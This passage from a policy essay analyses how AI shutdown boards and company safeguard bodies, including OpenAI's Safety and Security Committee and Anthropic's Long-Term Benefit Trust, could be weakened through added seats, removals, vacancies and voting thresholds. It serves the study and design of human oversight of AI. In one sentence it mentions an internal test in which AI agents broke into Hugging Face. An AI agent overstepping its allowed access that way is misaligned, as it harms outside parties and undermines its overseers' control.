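North Dakota's supermajority rule for its Supreme Court dates from 1918. Steurer (2025), in *North Dakota Supreme Court supermajority rule rare among states*, reports that a new party, the Nonpartisan League, pushed for it out of fear that the court would undermine its reforms. The court's chief justice has also defended the rule on principle, arguing that judges should defer to elected legislators. That argument is weaker for a shutdown board that checks a private company.

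One justice had withdrawn from the abortion case, and a district judge sat in his place, according to Dubensky (2025). Without a substitute, any one of the four remaining justices could have saved the law, because striking it down would have required all four votes. A board with a high voting threshold needs a way to replace members who have a conflict of interest, or the company could gain by creating conflicts. But whoever picks the substitutes has some control over the result, as in Venezuela.

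### Fixed numbers and majorities

A board's rules can require a fixed number of votes, such as three, or a share of the members, such as a majority of those in office. On a full board of five, both rules require three votes. If someone changes the number of members, the two rules can require different numbers of votes.

Suppose three of the five members want to stop a system, and the company or a friendly government adds four members who oppose stopping it. A majority of nine is five, so the three can no longer stop the system under majority rule. If any three members can order a stop, the three can still stop it no matter how many members are added.

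Removals have the opposite effect. Suppose four of the board's five members favour stopping, and someone removes two of those four and leaves their seats empty. Two of the remaining three still favour a stop, which is a majority. But if the rule requires three votes, the board can no longer order a stop unless the only opponent changes sides.

| Board | In favour of stopping | Majority of sitting members | Any three members |
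|---|---|---|---|
| Original board, three in favour | 3 of 5 | Stops | Stops |
| Four opponents added | 3 of 9 | Runs | Stops |
| Original board, four in favour | 4 of 5 | Stops | Stops |
| Two of those four removed | 2 of 3 | Stops | Runs |
| Two of those four replaced by opponents | 2 of 5 | Runs | Runs |

Departures can stop a board from acting if its rules require a fixed number of votes, as happened at the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. The FEC has six seats, and the law requires four commissioners to agree before it can take most important actions. From May 2025 it had only three members, so it could not take those actions even when they all agreed. The Congressional Research Service counted four vacancies that year, one of them disputed, which left two commissioners by October. The FEC told a court in April 2026 that it could not authorise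 its own defence in a lawsuit, since that also takes four votes (FEC (2026)). By the spring, 195 enforcement matters were pending, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026).

The FEC lacked a quorum through the November 2026 elections. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the Senate was expected to vote on 7 December on nominees who would restore it. The lack of a quorum kept the FEC from enforcing the law for more than a year and a half, without anyone having to win over a commissioner.

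A majority rule does not fully protect a board from the effects of removals either, because most boards also need a quorum, which is often a fixed number. FERC decides by majority, but in 2017 its two remaining members could not act because they lacked a quorum. In the example above, a board with a quorum of three could still act after two removals but not after a third.

A board could combine the two rules, so that a stop needs either three votes or a majority of sitting members, whichever is fewer. Three members of a nine-person board could then stop a system, as could two members of a three-person board. Someone who wanted to keep the system running would have to replace members rather than just add or remove them. The combined rule would fail if the people who change the membership could also change the threshold, so neither the company nor a majority of the board should be able to amend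 the rule alone.

A fixed vote threshold protects against added seats only when it applies to votes for halting the system. If the system needs approval to run, a rule that any three members can approve it becomes easier to satisfy as seats are added, because the new members can supply the votes. To resist this kind of packing, the rule should instead let any three members refuse approval.

### The cost of making a stop easy

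Rules that let a few members stop a system also let them stop it by mistake or for their own advantage. Perez uses the emergency button on an escalator to show both risks. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

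Requiring more votes for a shutdown makes the board less likely to halt a safe system but more likely to leave a dangerous one running. Suppose five members judge independently, and each would vote to halt a safe system 10% of the time and a dangerous one 70% of the time.

| Votes needed to stop | Chance of halting a safe system | Chance of halting a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
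| 2 | 8% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

The percentages are invented, but similar ones would give the same pattern. Raising the threshold from three votes to four prevents few mistaken stops and makes the board miss dangerous systems much more often. Real members would all rely on much the same information from the company, so their judgments would not be independent. If that information were misleading, most of them could be wrong together, and a higher threshold would prevent fewer mistaken stops than the table suggests.

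Adding seats makes a fixed threshold riskier. If any three members can stop the system, a board of nine would halt a safe system about 5% of the time, roughly six times as often as a board of five. A faction that wants a halt could also add three members of its own, who could order it even if every original member objected. The three-member rule is therefore safe only if no single interest can choose three members.

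High thresholds and balanced membership can make a body hard to capture but also hard to use. No party may hold more than three of the FEC's six seats, so one party's commissioners can never supply four votes by themselves. The commission's former general counsel Adav Noti told Michigan Public (2025) that it often deadlocked and accomplished little of value even when all its seats were filled. A shutdown board designed this way would be safe from control by one side, but if the AI system runs unless the board votes to stop it, either side could keep a dangerous system going by withholding its votes.

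Perez also examined 1,213 incidents in a public database of reported AI harms and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. This suggests that failures to stop AI systems are a real problem, but it cannot show that they are more common than mistaken stops, because the database doesn't collect harms from halting AI systems.

Mistaken stops can do harm. When Anthropic received the government's order in June 2026, it could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access returned only on 1 July. Anthropic said the safety flaw behind the order was narrow and already known. The government disclosed no specific national security finding, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right. The power to stop AI could also be misused, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how to keep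 an AI off switch from serving an illegitimate grab for power.

The harm a stop does also depends on whether people already rely on the system. Holding back a new model mostly causes delay and expense, but abruptly halting one that helps run hospitals or power grids could hurt people. This is a reason to require approval for new releases while letting established systems run unless the board intervenes.

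Making short stops easier to order than long ones can also limit the harm. For example, two of five members could pause a system for three days, but extending the pause would require a majority. Perez proposes that emergency stop orders give reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Quick review can also help. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, a company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider a stop order, and the government would have to answer within five days. The order would stay in force in the meantime.

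However, expiry dates bring back the problem of the default. If a stop lapses unless the board renews it, a faction can restart the system by emptying the board and waiting. The rules could keep a stop in force while the board lacks a quorum, but that would give anyone who wants the system halted a reason to keep the seats empty. Letting a court lift the order in the meantime would reduce both risks, if the court could act quickly enough.

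## Testing the tactics on company boards: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power to people who are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. Neither body is known to have had a serious fight with the company it checks. Other groups meant to protect a company's mission have had such fights and lost, at OpenAI itself and at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

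### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

The directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business had the legal power to dismiss Altman and keep him out. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. The board could not stop them from continuing the same work there, outside its authority. Courts rarely face this problem, because a government cannot move to another country to escape a ruling.

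The pressure on OpenAI's board achieved more than Roosevelt's threat to add seats did in 1937. It reversed a decision and changed the board's membership within days, without any rule change.

The episode is only indirect evidence about a shutdown, though, because the board dismissed a person rather than halting a model. Accounts of the board's reasons also differ. Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly played a part, and that former directors testified in 2026 about being misled by Altman. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety, prompted the decision. Employees might accept a delayed release more readily than the loss of a chief executive they supported. But an order that kept OpenAI's best model off the market for a year would reduce the value of their shares, and they could make the same threat again.

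### Ben & Jerry's independent board

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, whose 2026 paper Gioino describes, explain that the independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect that mission. Tensions stayed private until 2021, when the brand announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In response, several US states sold investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave its Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream there anyway.

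Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's owner. About a week later, Ben & Jerry's announced that directors could serve no more than nine years, including years already served. The limit barred three directors from re-election, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2007. Earlier that month she had said she would not resign under pressure, as BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

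Ben & Jerry's management said in a press release that the limit followed its parent company's rules and best practice, and that the changes would preserve the brand's social mission (Ben & Jerry's, 2025). The chief executive, Jochanan Senf, promised more transparency and accountability. The company also asked directors to reaffirm that they would comply with Magnum's code of business integrity. It added that an audit of its charitable foundation had found weak financial controls and conflicts of interest.

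Magnum has made more serious accusations against Mittal. While she was still chair, it said in a filing that she no longer met the criteria to serve, and it alleged serious misconduct in a later filing, according to CFO Brew (2026). In September 2026 Magnum told a New York court that she had been abusive, had appointed friends to the board, and had channelled about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers replied that Magnum was trying to intimidate her for advocating for Palestinian rights, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. Mittal is suing for defamation.

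If the accusations are true, Magnum had good grounds to want Mittal off the board. But a term limit is an odd remedy for misconduct, because it also removed two other directors and let Magnum avoid proving anything against any of the three. A limit meant only to renew the board could have started counting service in 2025. The term limit was worded as a general rule but removed a particular critic, just as a general eligibility rule kept András Baka from returning as president of Hungary's highest court.

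The independent directors and Ben & Jerry's then sued, but US District Judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the lawsuit on 21 August 2026. He held that the 2000 agreement gave the board only the powers it listed, which did not include suing in the company's name, as Inklebarger (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*. The directors therefore could not sue for the company over who had joined or left the board. They could still challenge the new eligibility requirements, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), so the court had not yet decided whether those requirements were lawful.

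Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that their experience is in civil rights, free speech, economic equity, and environmental and social justice. They may therefore turn out to be independent in fact. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that co-founder Ben Cohen argued the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. Letting directors choose their successors keeps an owner from picking them only while some of those directors remain in office, and at Ben & Jerry's all of them had gone.

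Fried and Reiter instead argue that the directors harmed both Unilever and their own cause, because Unilever made the sales in Israel permanent and then got rid of the ice cream business. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the 2021 decision, though a fall over several months can have many causes. The directors may have overreached, but Unilever had already overridden the disputed decision in 2022, and the later removals affected every decision the old board might still have made.

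### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states that supervise the nonprofit, agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI made concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had criticised the plan, counted 20 of them.

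The board of OpenAI's nonprofit appoints every director of the company and can remove them. It also chooses its own new members, and OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General gives no outsider a say in that choice. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to this board, which set out the committee's powers in a September 2024 resolution. The board can therefore decide who sits on the committee that can halt a release.

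Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee's independence depends on the few who do not. The agreement bars the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, from joining the company's board, but he can attend all of the board's meetings and receives the information it gets about safety. On safety and security issues, the agreement allows the company's directors and the committee's members to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. That duty may be hard to keep. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that, with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

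OpenAI also promised in October 2025 that within a year at least one other nonprofit director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By early September 2026, it had not named one. It had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Later that month the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets the purpose of the promise. But the promise was for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board when it was made.

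In 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions and requests for data had held up other models too. He also said that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, but it comes from the committee's own chair, who gave no details that would let outsiders judge how much was at stake. The company may still resist a long halt even though it accepted two delays.

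The committee may also lack the means to find problems for itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. Outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the security failures that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation into the break-in.

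The nonprofit could fix the staffing problem. Under the agreement, the company must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee still has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit's board has not asked for any.

OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the committee's rights over the company or the resolution that created its powers. The agreement with California refers to "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that the company cannot act until the committee approves. But under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is safe to release, Altman or a designated substitute makes the final decision. Both can be true if Altman decides and the committee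 can then overrule him. An empty or divided committee would hold up a release if the company needs its approval first, but would let the release through if the committee can only overrule Altman afterward.

### Which tactics would work against OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's managers cannot change the committee on their own, but the nonprofit's board can, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board. The table lists who could use each tactic and what obstacles the agreement with California creates.

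| Tactic | Who could use it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Adding members | The nonprofit's board | The directors' duty to the mission |
| Removing members | The nonprofit's board | A new chair must also stay off the company's board |
| Leaving seats empty | The nonprofit's board | No deadline for replacing the chair |
| Changing the committee's powers | The nonprofit's board, with the company where the contract must change | Notice to California, which could go to court |
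| Threatening to leave or withdraw money | Employees and investors | Nothing specific |

Adding members would attract the least attention. OpenAI must notify California before it makes a material change to the committee's authority, but adding a member doesn't change that authority. Only the chair has to stay off the company's board, so all the new members could be company directors. Suppose a four-member committee decided by majority, and three members wanted to halt a release. Adding two members who disagreed would leave the three with half the votes, one short of a majority.

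Removing a member would be almost as easy, though more conspicuous. The agreement made Kolter chair when the reorganisation took effect, but it did not guarantee him a term or require misconduct before the board could replace him. His replacement would have to be a nonprofit director who does not sit on the company's board, and there was no other such director until Christiano's appointment in September 2026. That appointment strengthens the nonprofit's independence, but it also gives the board someone who could lawfully replace Kolter. A board looking for a compliant chair would probably want someone other than Christiano.

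A vacancy would help the company only if releases go ahead by default. The unpublished contract presumably specifies whether they do and how many members must take part in a decision.

A change to the committee's powers would be easier for outsiders to stop. The company and the nonprofit would both have to agree to amend their contract, but this is a weak obstacle because the same people sit on both boards. Notice to California is a stronger one. The state must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority and prompt copies of contract amendments. It also gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The EU's Court of Justice took 17 days to issue its interim order on Poland's judges, so 21 days could be enough for a court to act before the change takes effect.

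California's attorney general cannot veto a change, however, and would have to persuade a judge that it broke the agreement. The agreement gives the state notice, information and access to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it alone. The attorney general could also consent to weaker terms. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of selling shares to the public, he would not be surprised to see the company ask for changes.

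OpenAI can alter what the committee sees without making any formal change. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls this a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases and not those it uses internally. The committee's authority is also clearest for releases. The agreement lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models, but the only halt it expressly mentions is a halt to releases, which would not cover an internal test like the one in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

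Employees can still threaten to leave OpenAI, as they did in 2023. But the committee can now delay a model without dismissing anyone, which should provoke less resistance, and its members can cite a duty to the mission rather than to shareholders. Fried thinks that OpenAI's guardians are no more constrained than they were in 2023, but that they will probably do nothing drastic in the near term because Altman selected the current board, in which case threats may be unnecessary.

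### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has less direct power over a model than OpenAI's committee. Under the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and those directors can overrule management. Anyone who wanted to keep the board from halting a model could therefore try to capture either the trustees or the directors they choose.

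The trust has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees. When Anthropic filed the prospectus in October 2026, one seat was empty and the other four belonged to Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

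Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders gained a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share also lets them decide the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that the company had asked its shareholders to approve this structure before the offering.

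The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. While all seven founders remain, four of them can therefore direct just over half of the votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so the smallest group that can keep it is three founders, two of whom could direct those votes.

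Other employees receive shares that carry no right to profits and let them vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. An employee vote could make it harder for founders or investors to weaken the trust. But OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board in 2023, so employees might not defend a body that delays their company's products.

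### Which tactics would work against Anthropic's trust

Adding seats to Anthropic's board would not by itself deprive the trust of its majority, because the prospectus gives the trust a majority of the authorised seats rather than a fixed four. If the board grew from seven seats to nine, the trust would elect five directors. If the opposition in Venezuela had held a similar right to a majority of the tribunal's seats, Chávez's coalition could not have changed the tribunal's balance by enlarging it.

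The right covers authorised seats, though, so the trust gets no extra vote when one of its own seats is empty. One was already empty before the share offering. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest.

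| Board before the share offering | Chosen by the trust | Chosen by shareholders | Who wins if each group votes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
| One trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | The shareholders' directors, by the chief executive's casting vote |

For about five months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not done so. Nobody appears to have engineered the delay, and the trustees could have ended it by appointing someone. Directors also don't have to vote according to who elected them. But a faction that wanted to weaken the trust would only have to slow its next appointment. Anthropic could slow it by objecting to candidates, if it has a say in the choice, or by withholding information about them from the trustees. A deadline for filling seats would help, as would a rule that the chief executive cannot break a tie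 while a trust seat is vacant.

Generally, only the trust can remove the directors it elects, and the founders cannot, so a director who opposes a release is safe from management as long as the trustees agree with the director. The trustees have less security because they serve one-year terms and elect their successors as a group. If they decide by majority, three of the five could replace the other two within a year without accusing them of anything. A judge on a nine-year term is much safer from colleagues. More importantly, the company still has no vote, but being consulted on appointments lets it influence them in a way that outsiders would find hard to detect.

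The company also has some say over other candidates for its board. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules because the trust elects most of the directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has used the resulting exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The exemption exists because an outside body controls the board, yet here it gives a manager a role that would otherwise go to an independent director.

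### Who could end the trust

Abolishing the trust would defeat it most completely. According to Fried and Reiter, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can do this and dismiss the directors the trust chose. Fried regards this as an advantage over OpenAI's structure. He predicts in Gioino's article that the trustees will back off from plans that investors strongly dislike, to keep their positions.

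That is an advantage if guardians tend to overreach, because the threat of abolition keeps them from doing damage and perhaps from provoking a reaction like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But a shutdown board matters most when it has to order a stop that investors strongly dislike, and trustees who always back off would be useless then. Like Roosevelt's plan, the threat could also influence decisions without anyone carrying it out.

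The evidence for Fried's view comes from very few companies. He and Reiter count only three that have given guardians the power to override investors, and Anthropic's guardians have not yet been tested. The guardians lost at the other two, but neither case shows that weaker guardians would have achieved more.

The threat is also weaker against a single decision than against a long-running policy, because a shareholder vote takes time to organise and directors could order a pause the same day. Investors could punish the trust afterwards, but they could not easily prevent the pause. The risk grows if the pause lasts for months, or if the trustees hold back now because they expect to need their positions later.

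By October 2026, loops wrote, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement that might commit the trust to choosing directors in a particular way. The company's charter allowed other shareholders to convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent, so any power to end the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished agreement. When the trust began, its rules allowed most amendments only with the trustees' agreement or a supermajority vote, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Changing the structure that came with the share offering requires substantial agreement from several parties, Stokel-Walker reports.

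The founders' special share may have changed who could use a supermajority vote against the trust. If that share counts in such a vote, the other shareholders have only 49.9% of the vote and could not end the trust without the founders. The founders could not end it alone either, and the number of other votes they would need depends on the threshold.

| Votes needed to end the trust | Share of the other votes the founders would need |
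|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which would supply some of those votes. On this assumption, the trust is much better protected against outside investors than it was before the offering, but the people whose consent matters most now include the company's chief executive and president, whom the trust exists partly to check. The founders have said that they want the trust to last, and their votes help them defend it from investors who do not. A court is in a similar position when a government has enough votes either to protect it or to make an attack on it succeed, because its safety then depends on what that government wants.

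The trust could become more exposed to investors when the founders' share disappears, because ordinary shareholders would then hold all the general votes. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving for three years, so that a hostile investor could not replace all the directors at once. KSL also reports that, even if someone outside the trust obtained its special share, the company's rules would require directors to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions require directors to weigh humanity's interests, and directors who wanted to release a model could argue that the release served those interests.

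The table brings the tactics together. It leaves out the unpublished agreements, which could add obstacles or remove them.

| Tactic | Who could use it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Adding board seats | Whoever can enlarge the board | The trust's right to a majority of authorised seats |
| Removing the trust's directors | The trustees | Generally, nobody else has the power |
| Removing trustees | Fellow trustees, by declining to re-elect them | Anthropic has a consultative role only |
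| Leaving seats empty | The trustees, or the company by slowing the choice | No known deadline |
| Changing or ending the trust | A supermajority of shareholders, probably including the founders | The threshold and the consent of other parties |
| Threatening to end the trust, or to leave | Investors, founders and employees | The time a vote takes |

### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Even a trust that nobody has captured can halt a model only if its directors get to decide. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic leave release decisions to the board. It isn't immediately clear from the prospectus who has the final say. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, expressly lets a committee halt a release.

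The two companies therefore have opposite weaknesses. OpenAI has given a committee written power to stop a release, but the committee's members have little protection from the board that appoints them. Anthropic gives its trustees and their directors more protection from management, but those directors may have no formal part in a release unless they ask for one. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust appears to have elected. Giving that committee a written right to approve releases would connect the trust's power over the board to the decisions it was meant to influence.

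Without such a right, managers could bypass the directors by not asking them, without having to capture anyone. The trust does receive advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and could object through its directors, but notice of a transfer isn't notice of a release. If the trustees learned of a dangerous release only when it happened, they could still replace directors who had failed to ask questions. The new directors could order the company to withdraw the model, but customers might have been using it for weeks by then.

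## Testing the tactics on government bodies

A company cannot choose the members of a government agency, so an agency with shutdown authority would avoid the main weakness of OpenAI's committee, but it would depend on politicians instead. For about 90 years, Congress could limit that dependence by barring US presidents from dismissing an agency's members without good cause. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for most agencies like it.

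### Humphrey's Executor

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair competition. It has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. Under the 1914 law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In 1933, President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. He did not allege inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. Humphrey sued and then died, and his executor continued the case to claim his unpaid salary. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It held that the FTC mostly filled in the details of laws and decided disputes, work it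 called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Because the Court did not consider this executive power, it held that Congress could protect commissioners from being dismissed without cause.

Congress relied on the ruling to create dozens of similar agencies, including the energy regulator FERC. The ruling also infuriated Roosevelt. Rexford Tugwell, a former Roosevelt adviser, suggested that it may have done more to provoke the 1937 court-packing plan than the Court's other 1935 decisions, and Justice Neil Gorsuch quotes him in a separate opinion in *Slaughter*.

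### How the protection ended

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned, as is customary, which left two commissioners from each party. In March Trump fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct and said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

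Trump's party thus went from two of five votes to both of the remaining two without any appointments. The limit of three seats per party did not prevent this, because it does not require the president to fill the other seats.

A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled against her six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them, and the Court counted all of this as executive power. It said that any agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties also exercises executive power. An agency that ordered a company to halt an AI system would closely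 fit that description.

Roberts also argued that if one elected person controls the executive branch, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes and can vote that person out. He added that agencies shielded from the president are still subject to politics, since they often become more dependent on Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that accountability is only one of the Constitution's values, alongside stability and impartiality. Presidents already influenced the FTC by naming its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities had shifted from one administration to the next. She also pointed out that the FTC's other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A president who can dismiss anyone can cut short a fixed term, remove the other party's members, or leave a commission with only its chair.

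Roberts's argument is stronger for broad choices about AI, such as how much risk the public should accept, than for a decision to halt one system. When a president dismisses members for wanting a halt, voters can blame the president only if they learn the reason, and the next election may be years away. The president may also want the system to keep running because the armed forces use it.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

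On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, which sets US interest rates. Trump had tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Court held that Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before any removal, and let her stay in office during her lawsuit. It did not decide whether Trump had sufficient cause to remove her.

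The Court based this exception on history. It regards the Federal Reserve as the successor to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control. An AI agency would have no comparable predecessor. The exception also has narrow support, since the vote was five to four and only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

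A dismissed AI commissioner would therefore probably be out of office during any lawsuit. In a 2025 case about two other dismissed officials, the Supreme Court said the government risked more harm from their continued use of executive power than the officials risked from being unable to work. That comparison leaves out harm to the people the agency is supposed to protect, a kind of harm the EU's Court of Justice did weigh in its interim order on Poland's judges.

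### What Congress can still design

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an "independent oversight body" license advanced AI. After the ruling, Mukunda (2026) still argued in *AI has no future without credible regulation* that AI needs a non-partisan agency guided by expertise. Congress could create one, but it probably could not stop a president from dismissing the agency's members. A federal agency of this kind remains a proposal. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late August 2026, according to Branch (2026) in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*.

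The ruling did not change the power the government used against Anthropic in June 2026. That order came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and presidents could already dismiss cabinet members at will.

Congress can still set an agency's voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests quorum and supermajority requirements. The Bulwark favours quorums because a president who dismissed too many members would leave the agency unable to act until the Senate confirmed replacements.

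The effect of a quorum rule depends on the default, as it does for any shutdown board. If systems run unless the agency halts them, a president who opposed a halt could dismiss enough members to break the quorum, so the rule would restrain only a president who wanted the agency to act. If releases needed the agency's approval, the president and the companies would have a reason to avoid such dismissals.

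A supermajority rule has the same limitation. Suppose a five-member commission could have no more than three members from one party and needed four votes to approve a model. If the president dismissed the other party's members, too few votes would remain to approve anything. The president would then have to nominate someone from outside the party and get the Senate's consent, but could look for a sympathetic nominee.

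Congress may also be able to protect a body's members from removal if the body has no power to halt anything. The Court suggested that its rule might not cover bodies with purely "investigative and informative" powers. Such a body could test models and publish the results, but it could not give orders to companies.

Another option is to require a judge's order for each halt, since federal judges have life tenure. But the Supreme Court treats the decision to go to court as a core executive power. So a judge could refuse a halt the president wanted, but could not order one unless an official had requested it.

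### Private verifiers and their licences

Some writers responded to the ruling by proposing to move part of AI governance out of government. Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one* to separate measuring AI systems from deciding what to do about them. Accredited private organisations would test models and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Elected and accountable institutions would still decide whether to impose a fine or a halt.

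In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that private verifiers can pay more than the civil service and adapt faster. They can also give the public expert evidence for checking the claims of both the government and the company, which the public lacked in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models. A president also could not dismiss a verifier's leaders by letter.

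A president might not need to dismiss anyone to stop a verifier, because a verifier cannot work without a licence. Freedman writes that a verifier that loses its independence would lose its accreditation, but does not say who would decide. If CAISI decided, the president would have leverage, because CAISI's head answers to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Withdrawing a licence would then have the same effect as dismissing a commissioner, and CAISI could justify it by saying that the verifier was no longer independent.

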